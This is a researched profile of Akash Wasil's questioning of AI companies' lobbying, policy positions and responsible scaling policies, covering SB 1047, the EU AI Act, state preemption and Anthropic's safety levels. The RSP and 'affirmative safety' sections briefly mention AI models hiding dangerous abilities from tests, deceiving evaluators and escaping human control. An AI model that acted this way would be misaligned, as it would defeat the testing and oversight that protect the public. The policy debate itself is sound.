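# Akash Wasil on AI companies' policy positions, lobbying and safety commitments

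## Who is Akash Wasil, and what does he want AI companies to say publicly?

Akash Wasil is an AI policy researcher who since 2023 has publicly pressed the companies that build the most capable AI models to state what they want governments to do, explain how they deal with lawmakers, and keep their safety promises. He mainly questions OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind. Most of his questions appear in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where AI safety researchers, including some who work at the companies, publicly debate each other. He asks about Anthropic most often, but has written that he does not mean to pick on it, since he thinks its competitors do worse on safety overall and do not fully accept the risks.

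### From mental health research to Congress

Wasil studied at Harvard and later began a doctorate in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from the National Science Foundation. There he worked on digital programmes to promote mental health and on uses of machine learning in care, according to the biography *Akash Wasil* from TechCongress, a fellowship programme that places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. He turned to technology policy and national security when he learned how the most capable AI models were progressing.

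He went on to work at three organisations concerned with AI risk: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and Control AI. Lawfare's undated biography, *Akash Wasil*, lists him as a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* records his latest dated post, a 2025 fellowship with the majority staff of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where he worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* named five fellows who were moving into full-time congressional jobs, not including Wasil.

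Well before the fellowship, in May and June 2023, he held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. In line with that experience, he later wrote that researchers often make the mistake of producing a paper of twenty pages or more and only then asking which policymakers might care. He advised that it usually works better to bring a page or two to the intended audience early and stay in regular touch. An office that learns about AI through such meetings depends heavily on who visits. AI companies visit too, and they know things about their own models that visiting researchers don't. This may help explain why several of his later questions concern what company executives have told members of Congress.

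### What a company can say, and to whom

A policy position is what a company says governments should or should not do about AI, and some positions commit a company to very little. In a forum debate in spring 2023, Wasil sketched four levels of concreteness for AI proposals in general, and the scale also works for company statements. The first level is a bare goal, such as making sure that nobody builds an unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can). The second adds loose ideas about means, such as safety tests or monitoring computing power. The third is a particular kind of rule, such as licences for models that take more than a certain amount of computation to train, with some details left open. The fourth is a rule with the threshold set and the forms drafted.

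Wasil thought the lower levels counted too. He argued against the view that AI policy mainly lacked good concrete proposals, and pointed out that legislators often pass vague language and leave the details to an agency. But a company that stays at the first level has said nothing that a legislator could use or a competitor could object to.

Lobbying is a company's effort to influence laws and rules, directly or through a trade association that represents many firms. It can overlap with stating a policy position. In October 2026, after Politico broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. This was lobbying, and the bill also set out a concrete policy position. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let a judge in Washington prohibit the release or use of a model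 only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company makes without a law requiring it. The company can change or drop the promise on its own.

What a company says in public and what it asks for in private can come apart, sometimes for decent reasons. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, gave Wasil an example. Suppose that the head of a company expects the European Union's AI Act to pass, and thinks it contains serious flaws that make the company's life harder without making anyone safer. The company might publicly support the goals of the Act and privately work to remove the flaws. Technically that is lobbying to weaken the law. (Stein-Perlman later called his comment misleading and partly a reply to a strawman,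 and agreed that companies and their leaders should say more in public about the regulation they recommend. The example still seems to me a fair description of how legislation works.)

Another, worse reason is that a company can gain by publicly supporting regulation in general while privately resisting specific rules. General support earns goodwill and costs nothing, whereas a specific rule costs the company money. An outsider who sees only the public statements cannot tell whether a company is doing this.

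### The April 2023 request on pausing

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on frontier AI work. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, called for an indefinite one in TIME. Wasil and at least one co-author knew of no statement from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic in response to either. In April they published a short post, *Request to AGI organizations*, in which they asked companies to work out their views on a pause, including their uncertainties, then write them up and announce them. They hoped that company leaders would write or endorse the statements, and that companies would encourage employees to give their personal views.

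In the post, they argued that the companies should say what they thought of a pause, but did not argue that a pause was a good idea. One of their three reasons was that the companies were well placed to contribute to the debate about whether and how to slow AI down, which would make society more likely to reach correct views. Another was transparency. When a company explains its reasoning publicly, others can judge how trustworthy it is and what it will probably do next, which matters most when it is seeking support from policymakers, the public or a particular community.

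Coordination is the most interesting of the three, because a statement about it could change what companies do as well as what people know about them. One company might say it would support a pause under certain conditions, with certain details of implementation. Another might say it would pause if a named competitor agreed to its terms. A company that would gladly stop if everyone did may keep going because it expects the others to, and its competitors may be in the same position without any of them knowing it. A conditional offer would reveal this without requiring the company to stop before the others accept. The companies would still need a way to check that everyone had really stopped, so the details of implementation matter a lot.

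Wasil and his co-author also accepted that a company might need to withhold its view, because some attempts at coordination might fail if everyone said openly what they believed. In that case, they asked the company to say that it was holding back for now, what it was working on instead, and roughly when it would give an update. This request is hard to refuse on grounds of confidentiality, because a company can meet it without revealing its view.

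The post ended by counting the company staff who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter: seven research scientists or engineers at DeepMind, probably no research scientists at OpenAI, and no employees at Anthropic. The figures cover different groups of staff, and the OpenAI figure is uncertain. They are also weak evidence of company policy, since people may decline to sign a letter because they disagree with it, fear for their jobs, or prefer to argue the point internally.

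The post drew one reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, from a reader who agreed with it. The reader thought the companies' silence made a fast and careless race more likely. The reader also thought the companies might know of business or research considerations that outsiders had missed and that would help a small field set its priorities. The reader guessed, without offering evidence, that the companies stayed quiet because of public relations and a fear of "tainting their own field".

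Companies have since put conditions like these in writing. Under responsible scaling policies, for instance, a company's further AI development depends on tests for dangerous capabilities and on safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill also resembles the conditional statement Wasil wanted, because it specifies the conditions for a halt and who would order it. But the bill covers the release or use of a model, so a company could support it while opposing any general halt to development, which was the question in 2023.

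In forum comments that spring, Wasil cautiously favoured the six-month pause, provided that it was enforced on every developer, at least in the United States. He was less sure about a voluntary pause by a few companies. He wanted to use the time to improve safety tests and policy ideas, and to build a larger coalition. He worried most that a pause would let more developers catch up with the leaders and so make the race worse, though he thought the prospect of further regulation might deter newcomers. Another commenter called the proposal "deeply flawed" and took it as strong evidence that the field mainly lacked concrete proposals. Wasil did not think the episode showed this clearly, and he thought the field had also lacked relationships with the relevant decision-makers.

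The distinction between an enforced pause and a voluntary one came up again in September 2026, when David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that nobody was stopping Anthropic and OpenAI from waiting if they believed their next models were too dangerous to release. He added that both companies already led the market in adoption, as reported in The News International's *Trump AI adviser David Sacks tells Anthropic, OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Sacks is right that a company can hold back its own model, but on Wasil's view this achieves much less than it seems to, because its competitors carry on.

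### Why he looks at dealings with governments first

In the exchange with Stein-Perlman, Wasil wrote that engaging with governments is currently one of the most credible ways for a company to show that it is committed to safety. If one company had slightly better internal governance and another had a better effect on how governments handle AI, he would call the second more responsible on balance. He added that a company is not automatically bad because its public and private advocacy differ, but he wanted people who rate companies to look into whether they do, along with the companies' policy proposals and public communications.

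A good argument for this standard is that a law also binds a company's competitors, whereas internal safeguards bind only the company itself, and only until it changes them. A company that helps bring about a strict law has also given something up, which makes its support more convincing than a promise. Wasil acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, but he thought the advantages of companies supporting and contributing to meaningful regulation were large enough to ask for it anyway. The harder problem is that much of this engagement happens in private, so outsiders often cannot see the behaviour he wants to judge companies by. His requests for public statements are partly an attempt to get around that.

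In a discussion of Anthropic, Wasil wrote that someone can believe a company does more good than harm and still be disappointed that it does not use its power better. He would rather people ask what the best actions available to a company are than whether it can show that it is not making things worse.

Wasil expects more public openness from AI companies' policy and communications teams than from individual employees, because explaining the company's position is those teams' job. He called it quite reasonable for any one technical researcher to feel that policy is complicated and defer to the company's leaders. But he said this leaves very little accountability, and he wanted technical staff, especially at Anthropic, to raise questions and ask leaders such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, the policy chief, to explain their views.

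Wasil's view of competition underlies these positions. He has ranked the safety of three ways to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers a race between companies the least safe. He thinks a project run by the US government, perhaps with allies, would be safer but still quite dangerous; he imagined it with a lead of one to three years over China. He thinks an international coalition with a lead of ten years or more would be the safest, though not guaranteed to succeed. That lead might give researchers time to try fundamentally different approaches to building AI. He would push for the coalition until there was enough evidence that it could not happen.

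Wasil put the companies last because they have so little power to stop the race. If the leading company discovered alarming signs of misalignment, meaning that an AI system was pursuing goals its developers did not intend, it could halt its own work, but the race would continue. Its main option would be to go to the government. A government that ran the project would be better placed to see the problem, slow down and seek agreements with other countries. Wasil also expected a government project to have stricter security, which would make China less likely to steal a model and leave everyone afraid to pause. He offered this as a tentative view and said a national project was not necessarily the best thing to campaign for.

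Other commenters disagreed with the ranking. One doubted that it was obvious once you count dangers other than extinction, such as a lasting totalitarian regime, and thought the concentration of power in a government project might make it worse than the corporate race. Wasil answered that power would probably end up concentrated either way. If AI progress accelerates sharply and the leader gains a decisive advantage from a superintelligence it controls, he argued, the only question is who that leader is. The commenter did not accept the premise and thought a stable world with several powers was at least plausible. Another objection was that a project begun as a race against China would be hard to redirect later, so it would be better to wait for one with better motives. Wasil replied that a company might build AGI in the meantime.

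These are real weaknesses in the case for a government project, and Wasil did not resolve them. His demand for openness depends much less on resolving them, because someone who fears a government monopoly on advanced AI has as much reason as he does to want to know what the companies are asking governments for.

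## What did he ask about lobbying and policy positions, and what answers did he get?

In 2024 Wasil congratulated Stein-Perlman on AI Lab Watch and suggested that he also look into how the companies deal with governments. He attached a list of questions, which he said had taken him about five minutes to think of.

### The questions for AI Lab Watch

Wasil based two of his questions on hearsay, and said so. He remembered hearing that OpenAI had lobbied against the EU AI Act. He had also heard a rumour that, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in 2023, members of Congress asked the company to help write a law on licences for AI models and it refused. Altman had recommended licensing in that testimony, so a refusal would look bad. But nobody in the exchange confirmed the rumour, and a company might refuse because it thinks an industry shouldn't write its own licensing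 law.

Wasil also asked company leaders to explain their public statements or fill gaps. Altman had said that AI might at some point need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Wasil asked what Altman meant and when he would consider such an agency worthwhile. OpenAI's leaders had partly answered this in a May 2023 statement, which proposed an international authority to inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. They did not say where the threshold should be, which left Wasil's question about timing unanswered.

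He also asked why Amodei and Clark had not publicly discussed specific government interventions. He wanted to know whether they thought some circumstances would call for a moratorium, or for governments to take over the companies, nationally or internationally. He thought OpenAI had said more publicly about this than Anthropic had.

Wasil also asked what the companies generally thought the US government should do, and which proposals they would actively support or help bring about. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues had already spent nine person-hours screening what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly endorsed. They found support for testing models throughout their life, including by independent auditors, and for coordination among companies and among governments. Most of this is at the second level of Wasil's scale of concreteness, since it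 names a means but no particular rule.

Finally, he asked how much each company spent on lobbying and what it was lobbying for or against. He pointed out that outsiders could estimate the spending from public data. The companies' positions are harder to establish, because federal disclosure forms list the bills a lobbyist worked on but not which side the client took. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, put the combined influence spending of Meta, Google and Nvidia at over $36 million in the first half of 2025, but that total doesn't show what any one of them spent on AI safety rules. The newsletter also reported that Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to much AI regulation, had started with at least $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Such donations would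 not appear in OpenAI's lobbying budget.

Stein-Perlman at first doubted that listing such questions would achieve anything, and he defended some private lobbying with his example of a flawed EU law. Wasil still wanted such cases investigated. In the first edit to his comment, Stein-Perlman accepted the case for more openness but said he was nervous about trying to settle rumours.

In his second edit, Stein-Perlman wrote that he had read reporting by TIME and by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. He now believed that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the EU AI Act worse, above all by resisting rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on). He considered this inconsistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said in public. He had therefore come to believe the first of Wasil's two pieces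 of hearsay. By June 2024 AI Lab Watch also had a page on the companies' policy advocacy, though Stein-Perlman had been collecting their statements since 2023.

Later tracking supports part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) reports that DeepMind lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 not to classify general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a label that would have brought stricter duties. The institute found no public information about such lobbying by Anthropic, which does not show that none took place.

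Google argued that the law should regulate downstream uses of AI, a view people can hold honestly. But that argument doesn't fit Stein-Perlman's original example, in which the company removes flaws that have no safety benefit. The rules for foundation models were the part of the Act most relevant to the dangers OpenAI had publicly warned about.

### Jack Clark's answer to Senator Booker

One item on the list concerned a recent answer Clark had given Senator Cory Booker at the Hill and Valley Forum, where lawmakers meet technology executives. Booker moderated a panel there in May 2024 with Clark, Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Andrew Ng of the AI Fund. According to Wasil, Booker asked Clark an open-ended question about his top policy priority, and Clark replied that it was getting the government to deploy AI successfully.

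The transcript in *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, mostly supports Wasil's account, but Booker's question was narrower than Wasil remembered. Booker asked what legislation "Senator Clark" would put forward "to regulate this space". Clark first said he would find ways to get departments to use experimental technology aggressively. He also wanted a testing and measurement regime to see whether the technology was working, and possibly more regulation if it kept failing. But he thought that "the greatest risk is us not using it". Booker said he had expected something that would "create parameters".

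Clark did not mention AGI, extinction or misalignment in this answer. The answer looks stranger in its exact wording than in Wasil's paraphrase, because Booker had asked for regulation and Clark began with deployment. But Wasil left out the testing regime when he later retold the story, although he had included it in his list for Stein-Perlman.

Clark had other opportunities. Booker had opened the panel by asking whether fears about AGI were overblown, and said he was "almost tired of" them. In the reply that the transcript attributes to Clark, the speaker called for product safety tests and a shared global framework, and warned against crushing a young industry. Some of the transcript's speaker labels look doubtful, so this answer may be someone else's. Clark later said that tests should prevent companies from unwittingly helping a non-state actor do harm. He thought existing laws and testing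 procedures would mostly be enough beyond that.

Wasil was left with two explanations, that Clark did not care much about misalignment or that he was not being particularly honest or transparent with policymakers. Wasil put this to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who was discussing the company with its critics on LessWrong, and asked what he thought of the policy team's official communications. Clark's words and a link to the recording follow in the thread, but Hatfield-Dodds did not answer the question there.

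Clark may instead have taken misalignment seriously and thought that a testing regime was the right first step, since regulators need to be able to measure a danger before they can regulate it effectively. He was also speaking briefly, to an audience interested in national security and competition with China, straight after Wang had complained that the defence department used too little AI. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that Clark mostly calls regulation premature or says that it should not be burdensome. If that is right, Clark told Booker roughly what he says elsewhere, which counts against the idea that he was hiding his policy views on this occasion.

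It doesn't settle whether Clark was open about the risks. In January 2024 he had told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" with lawmakers. An honest broker who believes that AI could escape human control should probably say so when a senator asks what to regulate.

### TechNet and SB 1047

In June 2024 Wasil made a broader complaint in *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* He wrote that Anthropic was again publicly warning about overregulation and had joined TechNet, a trade association with a reputation for opposing regulation. TechNet opposed SB 1047. He asked Anthropic to explain why it was joining such groups and why its policy team seemed to have advocated for almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional model evaluations. He thought a responsible company would at least speak clearly about the dangers of races and superintelligence,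 and about the need for governments to be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency.

Wasil credited Amodei for his 2023 Senate testimony. Amodei focused on people misusing AI, but he also said that humans might lose control of models and called for a law requiring models to meet certain standards before deployment. That proposal is a concrete policy position, stronger than anything Clark offered Booker.

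TechNet membership is weaker evidence. A company may join a trade association for many reasons and disagree with it on particular bills. For example, by 2025 TechNet supported federal preemption (a national law that overrides state laws), while Anthropic opposed it. Still, members support an organisation that lobbies against the kind of bills Wasil wanted, and he was asking only for an explanation.

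State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought the bill while saying they supported reasonable regulation, according to Pluribus News. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

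Wasil was surprised that the industry had not killed the bill early. He reasoned that a company wanting to look open to regulation should prefer to stop a bill quietly, because loud opposition damages its credibility.

Anthropic took a middle position and registered as "support if amended". It wanted the state to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them. That summer Wasil shared a Vox article that criticised these requests, though he said he did not endorse all of it. In the article Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the proposal to forbidding the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. He also said that Anthropic's amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which gave each one another chance to kill the bill. Stein-Perlman later made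 the opposite argument, that a company that thinks a bill is barely better than nothing may reasonably hold out for a better one.

One commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that the new agency might give guidance that did nothing to reduce extreme risks. In that case, the commenter said, it could be better to leave decisions to companies, which already have a financial reason to avoid catastrophes. The commenter also doubted that Anthropic was acting from self-interest, since it was perhaps the company best placed to comply and might gain if the law held back its competitors.

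Wasil replied that a company could still do anything else it thought useful, so the guidance would add to its efforts. He said that if the worry was a badly staffed agency, people should work on staffing it well. He admitted that poor guidance could waste a company's attention. He had not done the calculation, but he still suspected that the agency would be worth having even if its guidance had a 20 to 40% chance of being good and was otherwise useless.

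Roughly, if good guidance has probability *p* and benefit *G*, and useless guidance causes a loss *C*, the agency can expect a net gain when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If the probability is 20%, *C* has to be less than a quarter of *G*. At 40%, it has to be less than two thirds. The loss from wasted staff time at a few rich companies is probably well below either limit if good guidance would make a catastrophe less likely.

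But Wasil's odds leave out guidance that does harm. Guidance could do harm if courts treated compliance with it as proof of reasonable care, and a company then did no more than a weak standard required. Suppose the chances were 30% good, 60% useless and 10% harmful, and the loss from useless guidance were a tenth of the gain from good guidance. Harmful guidance would then have to do about two and a half times as much damage as good guidance did good for the agency to be a net loss on average. These numbers are invented, but judging by them, Wasil's conclusion seems fairly robust. The objection holds only if there is a real likelihood of seriously harmful guidance, and the commenter gave no reason to expect it.

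Wasil had another reason to dislike Anthropic's alternative. In a comment that did not concern Anthropic's letter, he argued that liability after a disaster would change little, because developers already have strong incentives not to cause one. Others replied that lawsuits would at least let courts obtain servers and messages to establish what went wrong.

Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, and in August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it was "substantially improved" and that its benefits now likely outweighed its costs. The company added that it was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten, in an account from the bill's supporters, wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support", whereas Stein-Perlman counted the company as neutral and thought many people had taken the letter as more supportive than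 it was. The letter's wording is closer to Stein-Perlman's reading. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### The missing cyber criterion

That autumn, the US Commerce Department was consulting on a proposed reporting rule for the largest AI projects. A company would have to notify the department every quarter if it was training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model" with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Wasil called the rule probably one of the most important things happening in US AI policy, and encouraged people to read the comments that 48 organisations had submitted.

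The proposed definition listed three dangerous abilities. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception. Anthropic's comment proposed a definition that kept the weapons and control criteria and dropped the cyber one, and the matter also came up in TechNet's response. Wasil asked whether anyone knew why, since he did not think that Anthropic had explained it. (Anthropic also wanted the definition to refer to catastrophic risks instead of serious risks to national security. This puzzled him less.)

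He got one answer, from a commenter who called it "wild speculation". The commenter noted that Anthropic's latest responsible scaling policy listed cyber operations as something to watch, and left open the possibility that strict safeguards would be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. The commenter speculated that Anthropic might expect automated discovery of vulnerabilities to help defenders more than attackers, and so be unsure that it needed close regulation. This is plausible, but it is a better argument against restricting such models than against telling the government about them. If defenders and attackers are racing to use a new ability, the government has a strong reason to know that it exists.

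The rule never took effect, and Anthropic has since treated cyber abilities as a serious danger. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company called its Mythos model too dangerous to release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to a small group of technology companies so that they could strengthen their systems. Anthropic also called cybersecurity capabilities "often dual use" when it described the safeguards on a later model, Fable 5. Giving defenders a head start fits the commenter's guess quite well, but it does not show what the company was thinking in 2024.

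### State and federal law since 2025

After the SB 1047 fight, debate turned to transparency laws and to whether states should make AI law at all. California's SB 53 of 2025 was much lighter than SB 1047. Anthropic supported it and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or worked with the federal government's AI testing centre. Anthropic's Clark criticised another state bill on the safety of the largest models, New York's RAISE Act. Trade groups representing Google, Meta and others opposed that bill.

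The split was clearer on preemption. In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Google had told the federal government that state rules could hinder innovation and had called for federal leadership on development standards. Anthropic also wanted a national standard, but opposed blocking state rules without an adequate one.

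This left Anthropic with critics on both sides. Wasil had accused it of asking for too little regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Wasil had wanted company leaders to explain their views, and Amodei did so in a long public statement, though he was answering Sacks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he stressed how much the company agreed with the Trump administration on AI policy, including its efforts to make the US more competitive.

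By 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Axios for *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that the company was promoting its policies at state level because they had a better chance there. Those policies were largely about spreading AI's economic gains. The same article reported that Anthropic, which described transparency as a first step, had backed state transparency bills while calling for a federal standard. In July 2026 Tokmakov's *The State AI Law War*, a lawyer's analysis, described both companies as lobbying hard for state AI laws "of opposite kinds".

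Rules that went beyond transparency remained rarer. In 2025 Stein-Perlman judged that Anthropic basically opposed them, although he rated its recommendations as better for safety than its competitors'. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 goes further than transparency by letting a judge block a dangerous model. It does not specify when a general moratorium would be justified, a question Wasil raised in 2024.

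## What would make a company's safety commitments binding?

Where no law sets conditions for halting AI development, companies set the only conditions themselves. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and Wasil began criticising it the next month. He welcomed the testing of models for dangerous abilities, but thought the company had promised little and had kept the right to judge its own safeguards. He feared that governments would settle for the same.

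### How Anthropic's first policy worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to what they could do, and attached safeguards to each level. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as a biological attack, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks. Abilities counted even if they appeared only after extra training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

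Anthropic promised to run these tests at least every time it increased a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) fourfold. Before it had an ASL-3 model, it would need enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and even a state could steal them only at significant expense. It would release the model only if leading experts spent many hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

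The policy did not yet define ASL-4. Anthropic promised to do that by the time it reached ASL-3.

### Hubinger's case and Wasil's reply

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in a forum post giving his own views that "RSPs are pauses done right". He said a good RSP contains a conditional pause, with a test that starts it and a requirement that must be met to end it.

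Wasil described what a good responsible scaling policy (RSP) would contain. A company would commit to running, for example, five specific tests for ten dangerous abilities, and would say what it would do if a model did badly. In his hypothetical example, if a model scored above 20 on the "Hubinger Deception Screener", the company would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a second, fairly conservative test. The company would also name its safeguards, explain why it expected them to work, and give evidence that the tests would be ready in time. It would also need a way to deal with competitors that ignored RSPs or published weak ones.

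The actual policies looked very different to Wasil. He found promises to improve security and have good safety techniques, with little detail about either. He summarised Anthropic's plan for ASL-4 as "please trust us to figure it out later". He pointed out that Anthropic had left itself an exception. He first described it as letting a company break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful competitor, and then, more narrowly, as covering a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. He thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would break its policy in the second case.

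Wasil's main complaint was about how people presented RSPs. He worried that the debate suffered from "motte-and-bailey dynamics", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Here the modest claim would be that a testing policy is better than nothing, and the bold one that it makes scaling responsible. Wasil feared that policymakers would believe the bold claim. He would have been more sympathetic if supporters of RSPs had said that they would love a moratorium, a licensing regime or a federal agency with emergency powers, and that RSPs might be nice in the meantime. Instead, he thought, ARC Evals (the testing group now called METR) had made campaigners for a moratorium look unrealistic. He argued that calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it more so, because the chance of getting a strong policy depends partly on who asks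 for it.

Hubinger replied that he agreed with the sentence Wasil wanted to hear. He was happy that people were making strong demands, did not think RSPs were enough, and was trying to make the demands concrete. He had deliberately told a story in which things go well, because he thought people need such a story to work towards, and he had listed ways it could fail. He also had a good reason for leaving ASL-4 undefined. Researchers could already test what models could do, but had no reliable measure of how well they understood a model, so any standard written in 2023 would be easy to game. He preferred to say openly that nobody yet knew what to put there.

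Another commenter argued in defence that writing a good RSP was a hard open problem, and that neither Wasil nor anyone else could write much better commitments. Wasil thought he could, given a week or two and a few advisers, because the bar was low. He counted three main commitments in Anthropic's 22 pages: run unspecified tests at set intervals, have good security before building models that could enable bioweapons, and define ASL-4 later. But he conceded that his improvements would probably burden Anthropic more, and that the company might refuse them because its competitors would refuse them too. He also thought the question was beside the point, because if nobody could write a good enough RSP, companies should be telling governments so.

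I think Wasil was right about this last point, and Hubinger's defence of the gap at ASL-4 supports it. Even if a company has excellent reasons for not knowing what to promise, legislators need to know that it hasn't made a promise.

### Did the policy name any condition for stopping?

The argument continued under *We're Not Ready*, a post by Holden Karnofsky (2023), who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping get companies to adopt RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Wasil praised him for saying this clearly, and said he would have been less critical of Anthropic and ARC Evals if they had done the same.

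Wasil then complained that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. A commenter called this "just patently false", said Wasil could not have read the policy, and described such "exceedingly lazy takes" as disappointing. The commenter quoted the policy's sentence on pausing, its security and testing requirements, and its definition of ASL-3.

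A third participant agreed with Wasil, arguing that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so it was hard to imagine the company wanting to scale and being unable to. Someone else noticed that "and/or" might allow Anthropic to delay a release while it kept building bigger models internally. The policy's defender replied that scaling and deployment had separate requirements, each with its own trigger, and that the security requirements could cause a pause on their own. But the defender granted that this was "a relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause" and that a lot depended on how ASL-4 would be defined.

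Wasil's complaint does not fit the policy's wording on ASL-3, which names a trigger and the required safeguards, and implies that a pause would last until those safeguards were in place. His complaint is accurate about ASL-4, for which the policy had neither a threshold nor a standard for continuing. It was also fair to doubt how much the ASL-3 condition would restrain a company that expected to meet it. Anthropic might have had to pause if its security work ran late, but once it had completed the required work, no test result would have required it to stop.

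Karnofsky's response came late and was more conciliatory. He disagreed with Wasil about the pause conditions, but accepted that early communications could have emphasized the need for regulation more, and said METR had since updated its post. He leaned towards agreeing that RSPs needed another name.

Karnofsky's deeper disagreement with Wasil was about tactics. Wasil had argued that a small improvement can do harm if it uses up a short period of political interest. He was thinking of the British government, which wanted something substantial to show its voters. Karnofsky thought people should accept an improvement, say that it was insufficient, and trust themselves to win that argument. Otherwise, he argued, coalitions become very hard to build, because people can often agree that a measure beats the status quo but rarely on whether it beats the best thing they might have got instead. This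 is a strong reply, but it depends on supporters saying that the measure is insufficient where legislators will hear it, which Wasil thought they had failed to do.

### Who should have to prove what

Karnofsky also asked how much proof of safety Wasil wanted. He said nobody knew how to rule out every way that stolen weights might later become dangerous, so requiring companies to do so would amount to an immediate pause. If Wasil wanted less proof than that, RSPs might already be compatible with what he wanted.

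Wasil had been working on this since April 2023, when he argued in a LessWrong post that companies should have to show that their models are safe, instead of outside testers having to show that they are dangerous. One of his reasons was that permanently losing humanity's future would be much worse than getting safe AI a few years later. He also doubted that tests would catch every danger, especially in a model with an incentive to hide it, and expected outside testers to usually have less money, expertise and access than the companies they were checking. He compared his proposal to US regulation of medicines, where the manufacturer has to do the research and the regulator waits for the results before allowing sales.

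Readers disputed the comparison. One thought the drug regulator had often been too cautious and preferred aviation as a model. Another answered that aviation is an easier case, because excessive caution there mostly wastes money, while people can die when a medicine is delayed and the regulator gets blamed either way. A blunter critic told Wasil that if he wanted to ban AI development he should say so, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The critic expected any workable version to become something else, such as a 6,000-page filing that only large companies could afford. Wasil replied that requiring evidence beyond reasonable doubt was quite different from a ban.

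Wasil, Clymer and colleagues gave a fuller answer in *Affirmative safety* (2024), proposing that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each. Their illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for major threats from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A developer would have to show that it was below every limit. The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor design must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The paper's limits lack a unit, though, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per model is very different from the same risk per year across an industry.

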